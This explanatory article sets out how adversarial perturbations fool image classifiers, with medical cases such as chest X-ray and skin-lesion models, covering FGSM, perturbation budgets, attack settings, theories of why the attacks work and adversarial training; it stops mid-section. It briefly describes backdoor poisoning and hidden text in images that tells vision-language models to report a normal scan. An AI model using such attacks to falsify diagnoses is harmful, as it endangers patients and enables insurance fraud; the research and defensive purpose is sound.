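# Adversarial perturbations against medical AI

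## What an image classifier does and what it means to attack one

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small to see, that is calculated to make a neural network give a wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Researchers described the effect in 2013 in networks that sort photographs, and since 2018 they have produced it in networks that read chest X-rays, retinal photographs and pictures of skin lesions. Medical networks get special attention because their output can affect which treatment a patient receives and which bills an insurer pays. Most published attacks are laboratory tests that researchers run on their own models.

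### From pixels to a diagnosis

An image classifier takes an image and returns a category, usually by first computing a probability. CheXNet, for example, is a classifier that Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained to detect pneumonia on frontal chest X-rays. The model is old, but researchers still use its architecture, DenseNet-121. Garrett, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) applied it to 5,824 X-rays in *Machine learning and machine learned prediction in chest X-ray images*.

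A computer stores the X-ray as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. In the common 8-bit format, each value is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A hospital's file usually has more pixels and finer shades than a classifier can take, so software reduces both first. The model in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022), for example, takes images reduced to 224 by 224 pixels and 8 bits. CheXNet's input is also 224 by 224, for a total of 50,176 pixels. Before classification, its software also rescales the pixel values to match the average and spread of ImageNet, the collection of everyday photographs used to train the network's starting weights.

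The weights are several million stored numbers. Each of the 121 layers multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies some simple operation (setting negative results to zero is a common one) and passes the results on. At the end comes a single number, the score, which can take any value. A function called the sigmoid squeezes the score z into a probability between 0 and 1:

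p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. A second version of CheXNet has one output for each of fourteen chest diseases, and each output has its own sigmoid.

Turning a probability into a diagnosis requires someone to choose a threshold above which the result counts as "disease", and people choose differently. *Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification via Deep Learning* (2022) uses 0.50. The COVID-19 model comes with a filter for abnormal lungs that uses 0.2. At that setting, the filter flags 90% of X-rays that show pneumonia or a lung opacity (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 67% of those that don't (its specificity), falsely flagging the rest. The threshold also matters to an attacker, who needs only a slight push to move a case from 0.22 to below 0.2 but a much bigger one if the case starts at 0.99.

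### Loss and gradient

Training finds the weights. It needs a measure of how wrong the network is on a given image, and that measure is the loss. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true answer. If the patient has pneumonia and the network puts the probability at 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it puts the probability at 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. (CheXNet's loss also gives extra weight to the pneumonia cases, because they are scarce in the training data.)

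The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per adjustable number. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises if that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. *Convolutional neural networks*, an introduction for radiologists, describes training as subtracting from each weight a small multiple of its gradient entry to lower the loss, then repeating the process with more images.

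Backpropagation can compute how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel, just as it does for each weight. Lecture notes from MIT describe an attack as varying the input while holding the weights fixed, whereas training varies the weights to lower the loss.

A network shrunk to a single layer makes the difference concrete. Let the score be the sum of each pixel value xᵢ times its weight wᵢ, and let y be 1 for disease and 0 for health. The two gradients are then

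- with respect to a weight: (p − y) × xᵢ
- with respect to a pixel: (p − y) × wᵢ

Suppose the patient is ill (y = 1), the network gives p = 0.9, and one pixel has value 0.5 and weight −2. The gradient for the weight is −0.05, so training raises the weight a little. The gradient for the pixel is +0.2, so an attacker who wants a larger loss brightens the pixel. The pixel's gradient depends on the weights, so an attacker who doesn't have them can't compute it directly. Much of the later research is about how to attack a network without knowing its weights.

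### The perturbation budget

An attacker free to change the image at will could simply swap in another patient's X-ray. The problem is interesting only with a limit on the change. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write the attacker's task as

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the clean image, δ the perturbation, f the network, y the true answer and L the loss. A norm measures the size of a change as a single number. This formula uses the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. An attacker may therefore change all 50,176 pixels at once, each by at most ε. The simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

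Papers give ε on one of two scales, so it helps to check which one is in use. On the 0 to 255 scale, a budget of 8 lets a pixel of value 120 change to anything from 112 to 128. Many programs divide pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which makes the same budget 8/255, or about 0.031.

Papers do not all report ε, the most any pixel may change, on the same scale, and some do not state the scale. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives ε = 0.007 for its best-known picture and explains that this equals one 8-bit step after the network's conversion of the image. On a 0 to 1 scale, one step is 0.0039. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) gives ε = 0.02 without stating the scale. That would be about five grey levels if the pixels ran from 0 to 1, and half as many if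 they ran from −1 to 1.

Other norms limit the perturbation differently. The 2-norm is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, and the 0-norm is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* uses attacks that alter only one pixel of a medical image, the smallest 0-norm a perturbation can have.

### Why a small norm is not the same as an invisible change

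The budget is a rough proxy for whether a person would notice the change. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the counterexample of a very slight rotation, which hardly anyone can see but which changes so many pixel values that the norm is large. Conversely, erasing a few important edges may produce a small norm and still change what a person sees.

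In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether pixel norms match what people notice. They showed volunteers photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and let them increase a perturbation step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different. Sixty-eight people took part, and 42 passed the attention checks. If the maximum norm matched human vision, viewers would notice every kind of change at the same number of grey levels. On the cat, they noticed a small rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels at a median change of 35 levels, and a square of 101 by 101 pixels at only 12. The position of the changes also mattered. Viewers noticed changes to 288 red values scattered at random over the cat at 62 levels, but noticed changes to 288 red values around its eyes at 37. No pixel norm can account for this difference, because the number and size of the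 changes are the same in both cases. Sen and colleagues also found that, of 27 much-cited papers that used pixel norms, about half did so because earlier papers had.

It is uncertain how far this applies to radiologists. The viewers were laypeople looking at animals, and they could flip back to the original, which a radiologist with a doctored X-ray normally can't do. But radiologists have years of practice at finding faint things in grey images, and they can adjust the contrast. Position probably matters at least as much for them, so how visible a speckle is would depend on whether it was in the dark of a lung or over the shoulder.

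The classifier works on a shrunken copy of the X-ray, while the radiologist reads the full-size image. An attacker who alters the copy inside the hospital's software changes nothing on the radiologist's screen, regardless of the perturbation's norm. An attacker who alters the original file has to find a change that survives the shrinking.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack tries to produce any wrong answer by raising the loss for the true one, while a targeted attack tries to produce a particular wrong answer by lowering the loss for that answer. The two are the same when there are only two categories, since the only possible wrong answer for a pneumonia patient is "no pneumonia". They differ when there are more categories. Finlayson and colleagues imagine two attackers who need a specific error: a dermatologist who wants the model to confirm a diagnosis that justifies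 an operation, and an insurer who wants mildly positive eye images to be classified as negative.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and can at most send inputs and read outputs. A commonly used taxonomy from NIST (2025), the American standards institute, subdivides black-box attacks by what the model returns. If it returns scores or probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how they shift as the image changes. If it returns only the final label, the search is slower. An attacker who can't send any queries can still build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they transfer to the target.

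Authors differ on where to draw the line between white-box and black-box attacks. NIST puts a grey-box category between them, for an attacker who knows, for example, the model's architecture but not its weights. Finlayson and colleagues used a second model, which they had trained themselves with the same architecture as the target, to make what they call black-box attacks. By NIST's definitions these are grey-box attacks, and they are easier than attacking a model about which one knows nothing. White-box attacks are worth testing even though an attacker seems unlikely to have that access in a hospital, because, as NIST notes, they show how a system holds up against the worst case.

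### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a stated attack has altered the images. This figure depends on the attack, so a model may get 80% of images right under a weak attack and none under a stronger one with the same ε. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack.

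Finlayson and colleagues trained a classifier to find pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Its clean accuracy was 94.9%. Its robust accuracy was 0% against their white-box attack of 20 gradient steps and 15.1% against adversarial examples from a second model.

Accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. A model that answered "healthy" every time would score 95% on a test set with 95% healthy patients. For this reason medical papers also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on a choice of threshold. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.6 and two healthy ones score 0.7 and 0.1. The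 sick patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a sick patient with a healthy one, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The two measures can disagree, as they did in the same experiment. As a control, Finlayson and colleagues pasted a plainly visible patch from another real X-ray onto their X-rays. Accuracy stayed at 92.1%, but the AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, little better than random guessing. Presumably most of the test images showed no pneumothorax, and the model still classified those correctly.

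Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and in ordinary medicine a figure well below that is a sign of a mistake. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* tells clinicians to check whether they have read the test backwards, taking high values for disease when low values indicate it. An attack can bring the AUROC below 0.5 without any such mistake, because it pushes each image away from its true answer, lowering sick patients' scores and raising healthy patients' scores. If the four patients above end at 0.2 and 0.1 (sick) and 0.8 and 0.9 (healthy), every sick patient scores below every healthy one and the AUROC is 0. In the pneumothorax test, it was 0.014 for the black-box attack and 0.000 for the white-box one.

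To reduce the AUROC to zero, an attacker must alter every image in the test set and use the true diagnosis of each. A fraudster would more likely alter a few scans to push the diagnosis in one direction, which would hardly change the AUROC over all of a hospital's patients. An AUROC of zero therefore shows how easily the model can be fooled, but gives very little indication of how many patients an attack would affect.

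### What is not an adversarial perturbation

Adversarial perturbations are often discussed alongside other kinds of tampering. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, so the harm is built into the model's weights. An adversarial perturbation leaves the weights alone and alters the input to a finished model, which NIST calls evasion. Terminology varies, and *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, which deals with clinical radiology, uses "adversarial examples" for both. In a backdoor attack, the attacker does both, planting a pattern in the training data and later adding the same pattern to an input to trigger the error.

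An attacker can also alter the medical content of a scan. *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018) used a generative network to add and remove signs of cancer in mammograms. A classifier that reports cancer in an image with added signs has arguably read it correctly, because the image now shows cancer, and a radiologist might well agree. An adversarial perturbation differs in that a human reader should still get the right answer.

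The newest of the three attacks is an instruction hidden in an image, such as faint or tiny text telling a model to report a normal scan. It threatens vision-language models, which take images and text as input, answer in text, and may follow instructions written in an image. The attacker doesn't need the model's gradients. CheXNet is immune because it cannot follow instructions, but it is still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

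## The discovery of adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method, 2013 to 2014

Spammers were fooling classifiers well before anyone tried to fool a neural network. They misspelt words typical of spam and added words from ordinary mail. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few such changes can get a message past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word, and still leave the message readable. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field of adversarial machine learning from that work.

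### The smallest change that works

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a network which classifies a photograph correctly can misclassify a nearly identical one. This was surprising because researchers had assumed that a change too small to alter what a picture shows would not alter the network's classification. Szegedy worked at Google, and Ian Goodfellow, then at the University of Montreal, was one of his six co-authors.

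They took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes the network f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

The last condition keeps every pixel within the range of a real image. An attack with a perturbation budget instead sets a maximum size for the change and increases the model's error as much as possible within that limit.

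Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network in practice. One difficulty is that the label gives no sign of progress, because it stays the same until it suddenly flips. So Szegedy and colleagues put the loss in its place, which changes gradually, and solved

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

The constant c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalised. If it is too high, the optimisation leaves the image almost unchanged and the label does not flip. If it is too low, the perturbation is larger than necessary. They searched for a value of c that flips the label with a small r, using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine that uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss. The method needs many passes through the network for each image and may miss the smallest perturbation.

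The attack succeeded on every image tested. AlexNet, an eight-layer network trained on the ImageNet photographs, classified a set of randomly chosen pictures correctly but labelled every one an ostrich after the perturbation. Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a 0 to 1 scale, or less than two grey levels out of 255.

Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation has almost no effect on a network's accuracy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. A person could hardly read the digits, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

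They also tested whether a perturbation depends on the quirks of one network. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on one half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the other. Then they computed perturbations of the test digits against A alone and tested all three networks on the perturbed digits.

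| Change to the test digits | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation made for A, average size 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same perturbation enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The perturbations do transfer to C, but they have to be larger to have much effect. A change just large enough to fool A raises C's error by only a few points more than random noise does. When the change is enlarged by more than half, C gets 43% wrong, even though it was trained on none of A's images.

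Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for adversarial examples. They calculated the maximum factor by which each layer of AlexNet can magnify the difference between two inputs, and got values between 2.75 and 11. Multiplying the eight factors gives an upper limit of nearly 800,000 for the whole network. Such a large limit doesn't prove that any adversarial example exists, but it allows a tiny change to grow much larger as it passes through the network.

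They also suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, which have zero probability of being drawn at random from the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to every real number. On this view, the space of images is full of tiny regions where the model makes errors, but a test set almost never includes an image from one of them.

### The linear explanation

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that pockets were not needed to explain adversarial examples. They thought deep networks were vulnerable because they are too linear, contrary to the usual suspicion that they are too non-linear, with a very irregular boundary between one answer and the next.

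Their argument starts with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If w is the list of weights, x the image and η the perturbation, the new score is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The attack therefore shifts the score by w·η. Each pixel contributes its weight times its own change, independently of the others. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker's best choice is to change every pixel by the full ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative:

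η = ε sign(w)

Every product is now positive, so nothing cancels. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score grows by

w·η = εmn

The budget puts no limit on the sum, so an image with more inputs allows a larger shift for the same ε.

An invented example gives an idea of the sizes. Take a colour photograph of a skin lesion, 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a linear classifier for malignancy has weights that are all either +0.001 or −0.001, and let ε be 0.007, just under two grey levels out of 255. The aligned perturbation shifts the score by

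0.007 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 1.05

If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The typical size of the sum then grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 388:

0.007 × 0.001 × 388 ≈ 0.003

Suppose the classifier puts the probability of malignancy at 40%, which corresponds to a score of −0.41. Random noise leaves the probability at 40%. The aligned perturbation changes no value in the photograph by more than the noise did, but it raises the score to 0.65 and the probability to about 66%. If the threshold is 50%, the diagnosis changes from benign to malignant.

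Designers build deep networks from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges, because such parts are easier to train, though the network as a whole isn't linear. The most common part sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Another, the maxout unit, outputs the largest of several linear functions. Goodfellow and colleagues supposed that a network made of such parts stays close enough to linear around any given image for the same method to work.

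### The fast gradient sign method

To attack a deep network in this way, one needs something to play the part of the weights. The gradient of the loss does this. Near the image x, the loss J is approximately

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇ₓJ

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient with respect to the inputs. This has the same form as the linear score, so it has the same solution:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the true answer. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM.

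FGSM is fast because it needs only one run of backpropagation, which gives the gradient for all 150,528 inputs at once. It then moves each input by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. L-BFGS instead searches step by step, computing a new gradient after every move and starting again for every value of c.

For the invented skin classifier, FGSM is exact. The gradient of the loss with respect to each input is that input's weight times the same factor, p − y, so the signs give the worst perturbation that the budget allows. For a deep network, FGSM assumes that the slope at the starting image still holds a distance ε away, which may not be true. FGSM also does not search for the smallest perturbation.

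In 2014 tests, the fast gradient sign method caused high error rates in several image classifiers. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on a 0 to 1 scale, a softmax classifier, which is linear apart from a last step that turns scores into probabilities, misclassified 99.9% of the adversarial examples. A maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1. Preprocessing had given the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this ε is not on either of the usual pixel scales. In a famous example from ImageNet, the GoogLeNet network classified a panda as a gibbon at ε = 0.007.

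The change to the MNIST images is plainly visible, since 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this was acceptable because MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. The panda image does look unaltered, but it is a single example with no error rate.

They also tested other explanations. If each network had its own weaknesses, averaging several networks should cancel them out. But an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples when the attack targeted all twelve, and 87.9% when it targeted only one. If classifiers failed because they never learn what real images look like, a network trained to model the images themselves should do better, but the one they tried had an error rate of 97.5%.

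They also used linearity to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the direction of a perturbation is what matters, it can raise another network's loss by pointing only roughly along that network's gradient. When they increased ε along the FGSM direction for one digit, the network gave wrong answers over long, continuous ranges of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets.

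They also suggested that all these networks come to resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. To check, they gave a maxout network's adversarial examples to a softmax classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is strongly non-linear and responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both got an example wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was only 54.3%. This fits the theory, though they admitted that the theory doesn't account for every shared mistake.

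The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. However, such networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train deep versions failed. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models which are easy to train are also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

### Objections to the linear explanation

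FGSM works, and everyone accepts that. The explanation behind it has had a rougher time.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the shift εmn is only half of the comparison. If an image has more inputs, the ordinary score w·x grows as well, and the shift may be no larger relative to the score than before. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of inputs by about 50, and trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at both sizes. To make 99% of the digits come out wrong, the attack needed an average change of about 0.16 per pixel in the small images and about the same in the large ones. So the number of pixels alone doesn't make a classifier more vulnerable. (An enlarged digit contains no new detail, however, and the test doesn't settle what happens when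 a bigger image brings more to look at.)

They also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples, which showed that linearity and a large number of inputs aren't enough to produce them. Its images had 100 by 100 pixels, giving it 10,000 inputs. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. To change its classification, an attacker has to turn the right half from black through grey towards white, and by then a person would classify the image differently too.

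Their own explanation is that the boundary between classes tilts too close to the data. Real images fill only a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel values. Training makes the boundary cross this sheet in the right place but does little to constrain the angle at which it crosses.

Two pixels are enough to see how this works. Suppose the first pixel is 0 in healthy patients and 1 in sick ones, while the second is always within 0.001 of 0.5 and has no bearing on the disease. A sensible classifier puts the boundary at 0.5 on the first pixel, and an attacker has to change that pixel by 0.5. Now take a classifier with the score

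(first pixel − 0.5) + 100 × (second pixel − 0.5)

and let it answer "sick" when the score is positive. A healthy patient scores between −0.6 and −0.4 and a sick one between 0.4 and 0.6, so this classifier never makes a mistake either. But changing the second pixel by just over 0.005 now flips the answer for a typical patient. The tilt costs no accuracy, and no ordinary test would reveal it.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) summarizes the idea as the boundary tilting along directions in which the data hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin controlled the tilt of a linear classifier through the penalty on large weights during training. With a heavy penalty the boundary barely tilted, and with a light one the classifier overfitted and strong adversarial examples appeared. The 2013 experiments by Szegedy and colleagues hint at the same effect. When they raised this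 penalty on a linear MNIST classifier from its lowest to its highest setting, the average distortion needed to fool it rose from 0.062 to 0.14, but the error on clean digits also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

The tilted boundary can't fully explain adversarial examples in deep networks. It accounts only for those that lie off the sheet of real images, but Stutz and colleagues found some on the sheet itself in 2019, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes. That paper attributes adversarial examples to the set of inputs that a network accepts as belonging to a category, which it argues has far too many dimensions.

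Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested linearity more directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A network of the common type is made up of pieces. It is exactly linear within each piece, and its slope changes at the edges. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm finds every edge along a straight line between two images, and they used it to count the edges between a clean image and its FGSM example. If the linear explanation held strictly, the two images would lie on the same piece.

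The line crossed many pieces. On MNIST, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many as a line of the same length in a random direction. The theory could still hold if the pieces had nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradients further along the line. The average error was over 250%.

The factor of 1.36 is modest, and about a quarter of the lines showed no excess at all. The error in the gradient is stronger evidence against the linearity theory. Even stronger evidence is that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces along such lines, and so were more linear than ordinary ones. If excessive linearity caused the vulnerability, one would expect them to be less linear. FGSM can still succeed, since it needs only enough of the signs to remain correct. But the measurements contradict the stronger claim that a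 trained network is close to a flat plane between an image and its adversarial example.

### Fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) shifted the focus from the shape of the network to the content of the data. They suggested that images contain patterns that predict the right answer but that a tiny change can reverse, and that networks learn these patterns because training rewards any pattern that helps predict the answer.

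Their definitions make this precise. Let y be +1 or −1 for the two classes, and let a feature f be any number computed from the image, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

average of y·f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image:

average of the minimum over δ of y·f(x + δ) > 0

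A faint texture that is more common in malignant lesions would help a model predict malignancy, but it would not be robust, since an attacker could erase or add it by changing pixel values by one or two grey levels.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a human. For each training image, they picked a random target class, added a small adversarial perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and relabelled the image to match. For example, a picture of a dog with an invisible "cat" perturbation was labelled a cat. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

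The new network learned something useful, which it should not have done if perturbations were meaningless noise that happens to upset one network. It classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it got 87.9% right, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training.

One objection is that visible content may have leaked into the perturbations. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random targets. But Ilyas and colleagues had also run a harsher version, in which every image of a class received the same wrong target. A network that relied on visible features would learn to call all dogs cats, for example, and would then fail on real dogs. Leakage therefore can't easily explain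 the accuracy in this version, which was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

The account would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since two networks trained on the same kind of data tend to learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled set with fixed targets. The architectures that learned most from it were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples from the original network.

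Fragile features don't explain every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that reflect faults in the classifier rather than any property of the data. They don't transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues claim that fragile features are enough to make a network vulnerable, but they accept that there can be other causes.

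If Ilyas and colleagues are right, some of a medical image classifier's accuracy may come from patterns that no radiologist can see and that an attacker can reverse. Making the classifier resistant to attack could then reduce its accuracy, although the researchers also describe artificial cases in which a classifier can be both accurate and resistant.

### What recent theory has settled

Researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist. Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, called the question open and offered a possible explanation from learning theory. As a classifier is trained on more data, its chance of making an error can shrink towards zero while its worst error shrinks much more slowly, and an attacker looks for the worst error. Barati and colleagues conceded that this doesn't explain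 why adversarial examples transfer between architectures.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, also found no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. They suspect superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. In small artificial models, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they report only that changing robustness changed superposition, so the evidence that superposition causes the weakness comes from the small models.

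A network can be vulnerable to adversarial examples even without bad data or bad training. Mathematicians have shown in a series of proofs that fully connected networks with random weights, which have had no training, have adversarial examples very close to almost any input. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) extended this to convolutional networks, the type used for most image classifiers in this field. It didn't show how to find the examples, and its upper bound on their distance from the input was larger than necessary.

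In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) closed both gaps. They proved that for an input x with d values, a perturbation of length about ‖x‖/√d is enough. For the skin photograph, which has 150,528 values, that is 1/388 of the image's length, times a constant that depends on the architecture. A single gradient step finds such a perturbation with a probability of at least 95%. A much smaller perturbation would not be enough, because even a linear classifier with random weights requires one of about this length.

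The outline of the proof is short. The network answers according to the sign of its output. Daniely and Mehalel show that

- the output at x is at most some constant a in size
- the gradient at x has a length of at least some constant C
- anywhere within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient differs from the one at x by at most C/3.

The slope therefore stays at 2C/3 or more throughout that neighbourhood. Following the slope for a distance of 2a/C, in the direction that pushes the output toward the opposite sign, changes the output by at least 4a/3. This is more than a, so the sign flips. A more technical version of the argument replaces this path with a single step.

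The linear explanation of 2014 amounts to saying that the gradient hardly changes near the input. This is now a theorem for random networks, provided that the depth is fixed, the layers don't widen much from one to the next, and the units are smooth. The last condition excludes the popular ReLU units, which cut off sharply at zero, though Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold for them too. More importantly, hospitals don't use random networks, and in the trained networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured, the gradient changed a great deal over similar distances.

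These proofs also can't explain transfer. Two networks with independent random weights have unrelated gradients, so a perturbation computed for one should affect the other no more than noise would. Yet perturbations did transfer between the networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on separate halves of MNIST. The weaknesses these networks shared must have come from the digits or from the way the networks learned them, and of the explanations so far, fragile features account for this most naturally.

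## Training networks on attacks, and the stronger attacks that followed, 2014 to 2018

The obvious remedy for adversarial examples is adversarial training, which adds them to the training data with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues tried this in 2013, but their attack was too slow to supply examples in bulk. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) let Goodfellow and colleagues make new examples at every step of training.

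### Training on a one-step attack

They replaced the usual loss J with the average of two losses, one on the clean image and one on its FGSM example:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

Each training step makes adversarial examples against the current weights θ and then adjusts the weights to lower both losses. The next step makes new examples against the new weights, so the network can't just memorise a fixed set.

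For a linear classifier, the effect can be worked out exactly. Let y be +1 or −1 for the two classes and let s be the score, so that the classifier is right when ys is positive. The usual loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)). FGSM lowers ys by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the weights, so the loss on the adversarial example is

log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − ys))

Training can reduce this loss by shrinking the weights or by raising ys well above ε‖w‖₁. Once ys is high enough, the loss is close to zero and does little to shrink the weights further, whereas an ordinary penalty on large weights keeps shrinking them. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25 (pixel values from 0 to 1), while a weight penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% error on its training images.

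Adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, averaged 0.782% error with adversarial training and 1.14% without it. Adversarial training also reduced the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely give the network difficult examples to learn from.

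The 17.9% error rate was measured using the same one-step attack that the network had trained on, and nobody yet knew how the network would do against a stronger one. When it misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Training on attacks nevertheless looked like a solution because it took little compute and improved accuracy on clean images as well as resistance to attack.

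Adversarial examples also transferred between the two networks. Those made against the new network caused a 40.9% error rate in the original. Those made against the original caused a 19.6% error rate in the new one, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples made against the new network itself. An attacker with the new network's weights should do at least as well as one without them, since he can always use the other attacker's images. The higher error rate from transferred examples was therefore a warning sign, but the difference was small, and researchers took three years to work out what it meant.

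### Iterated attacks and printed photographs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, dropped FGSM's assumption of a constant slope by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient after each:

x₀ = x, xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₙ, y)))

Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The step α was one grey level out of 255, and the attack used 20 steps for a budget ε of 16. A second version of this iterated FGSM pushes the image towards the category to which the network assigns the lowest probability. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, many of them similar, so an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another.

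To test whether the perturbations still work in the physical world, they then printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, cropped the photos automatically and gave them to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Each experiment used 102 randomly chosen images. The table shows the network's accuracy at ε = 16 on a 0 to 255 scale.

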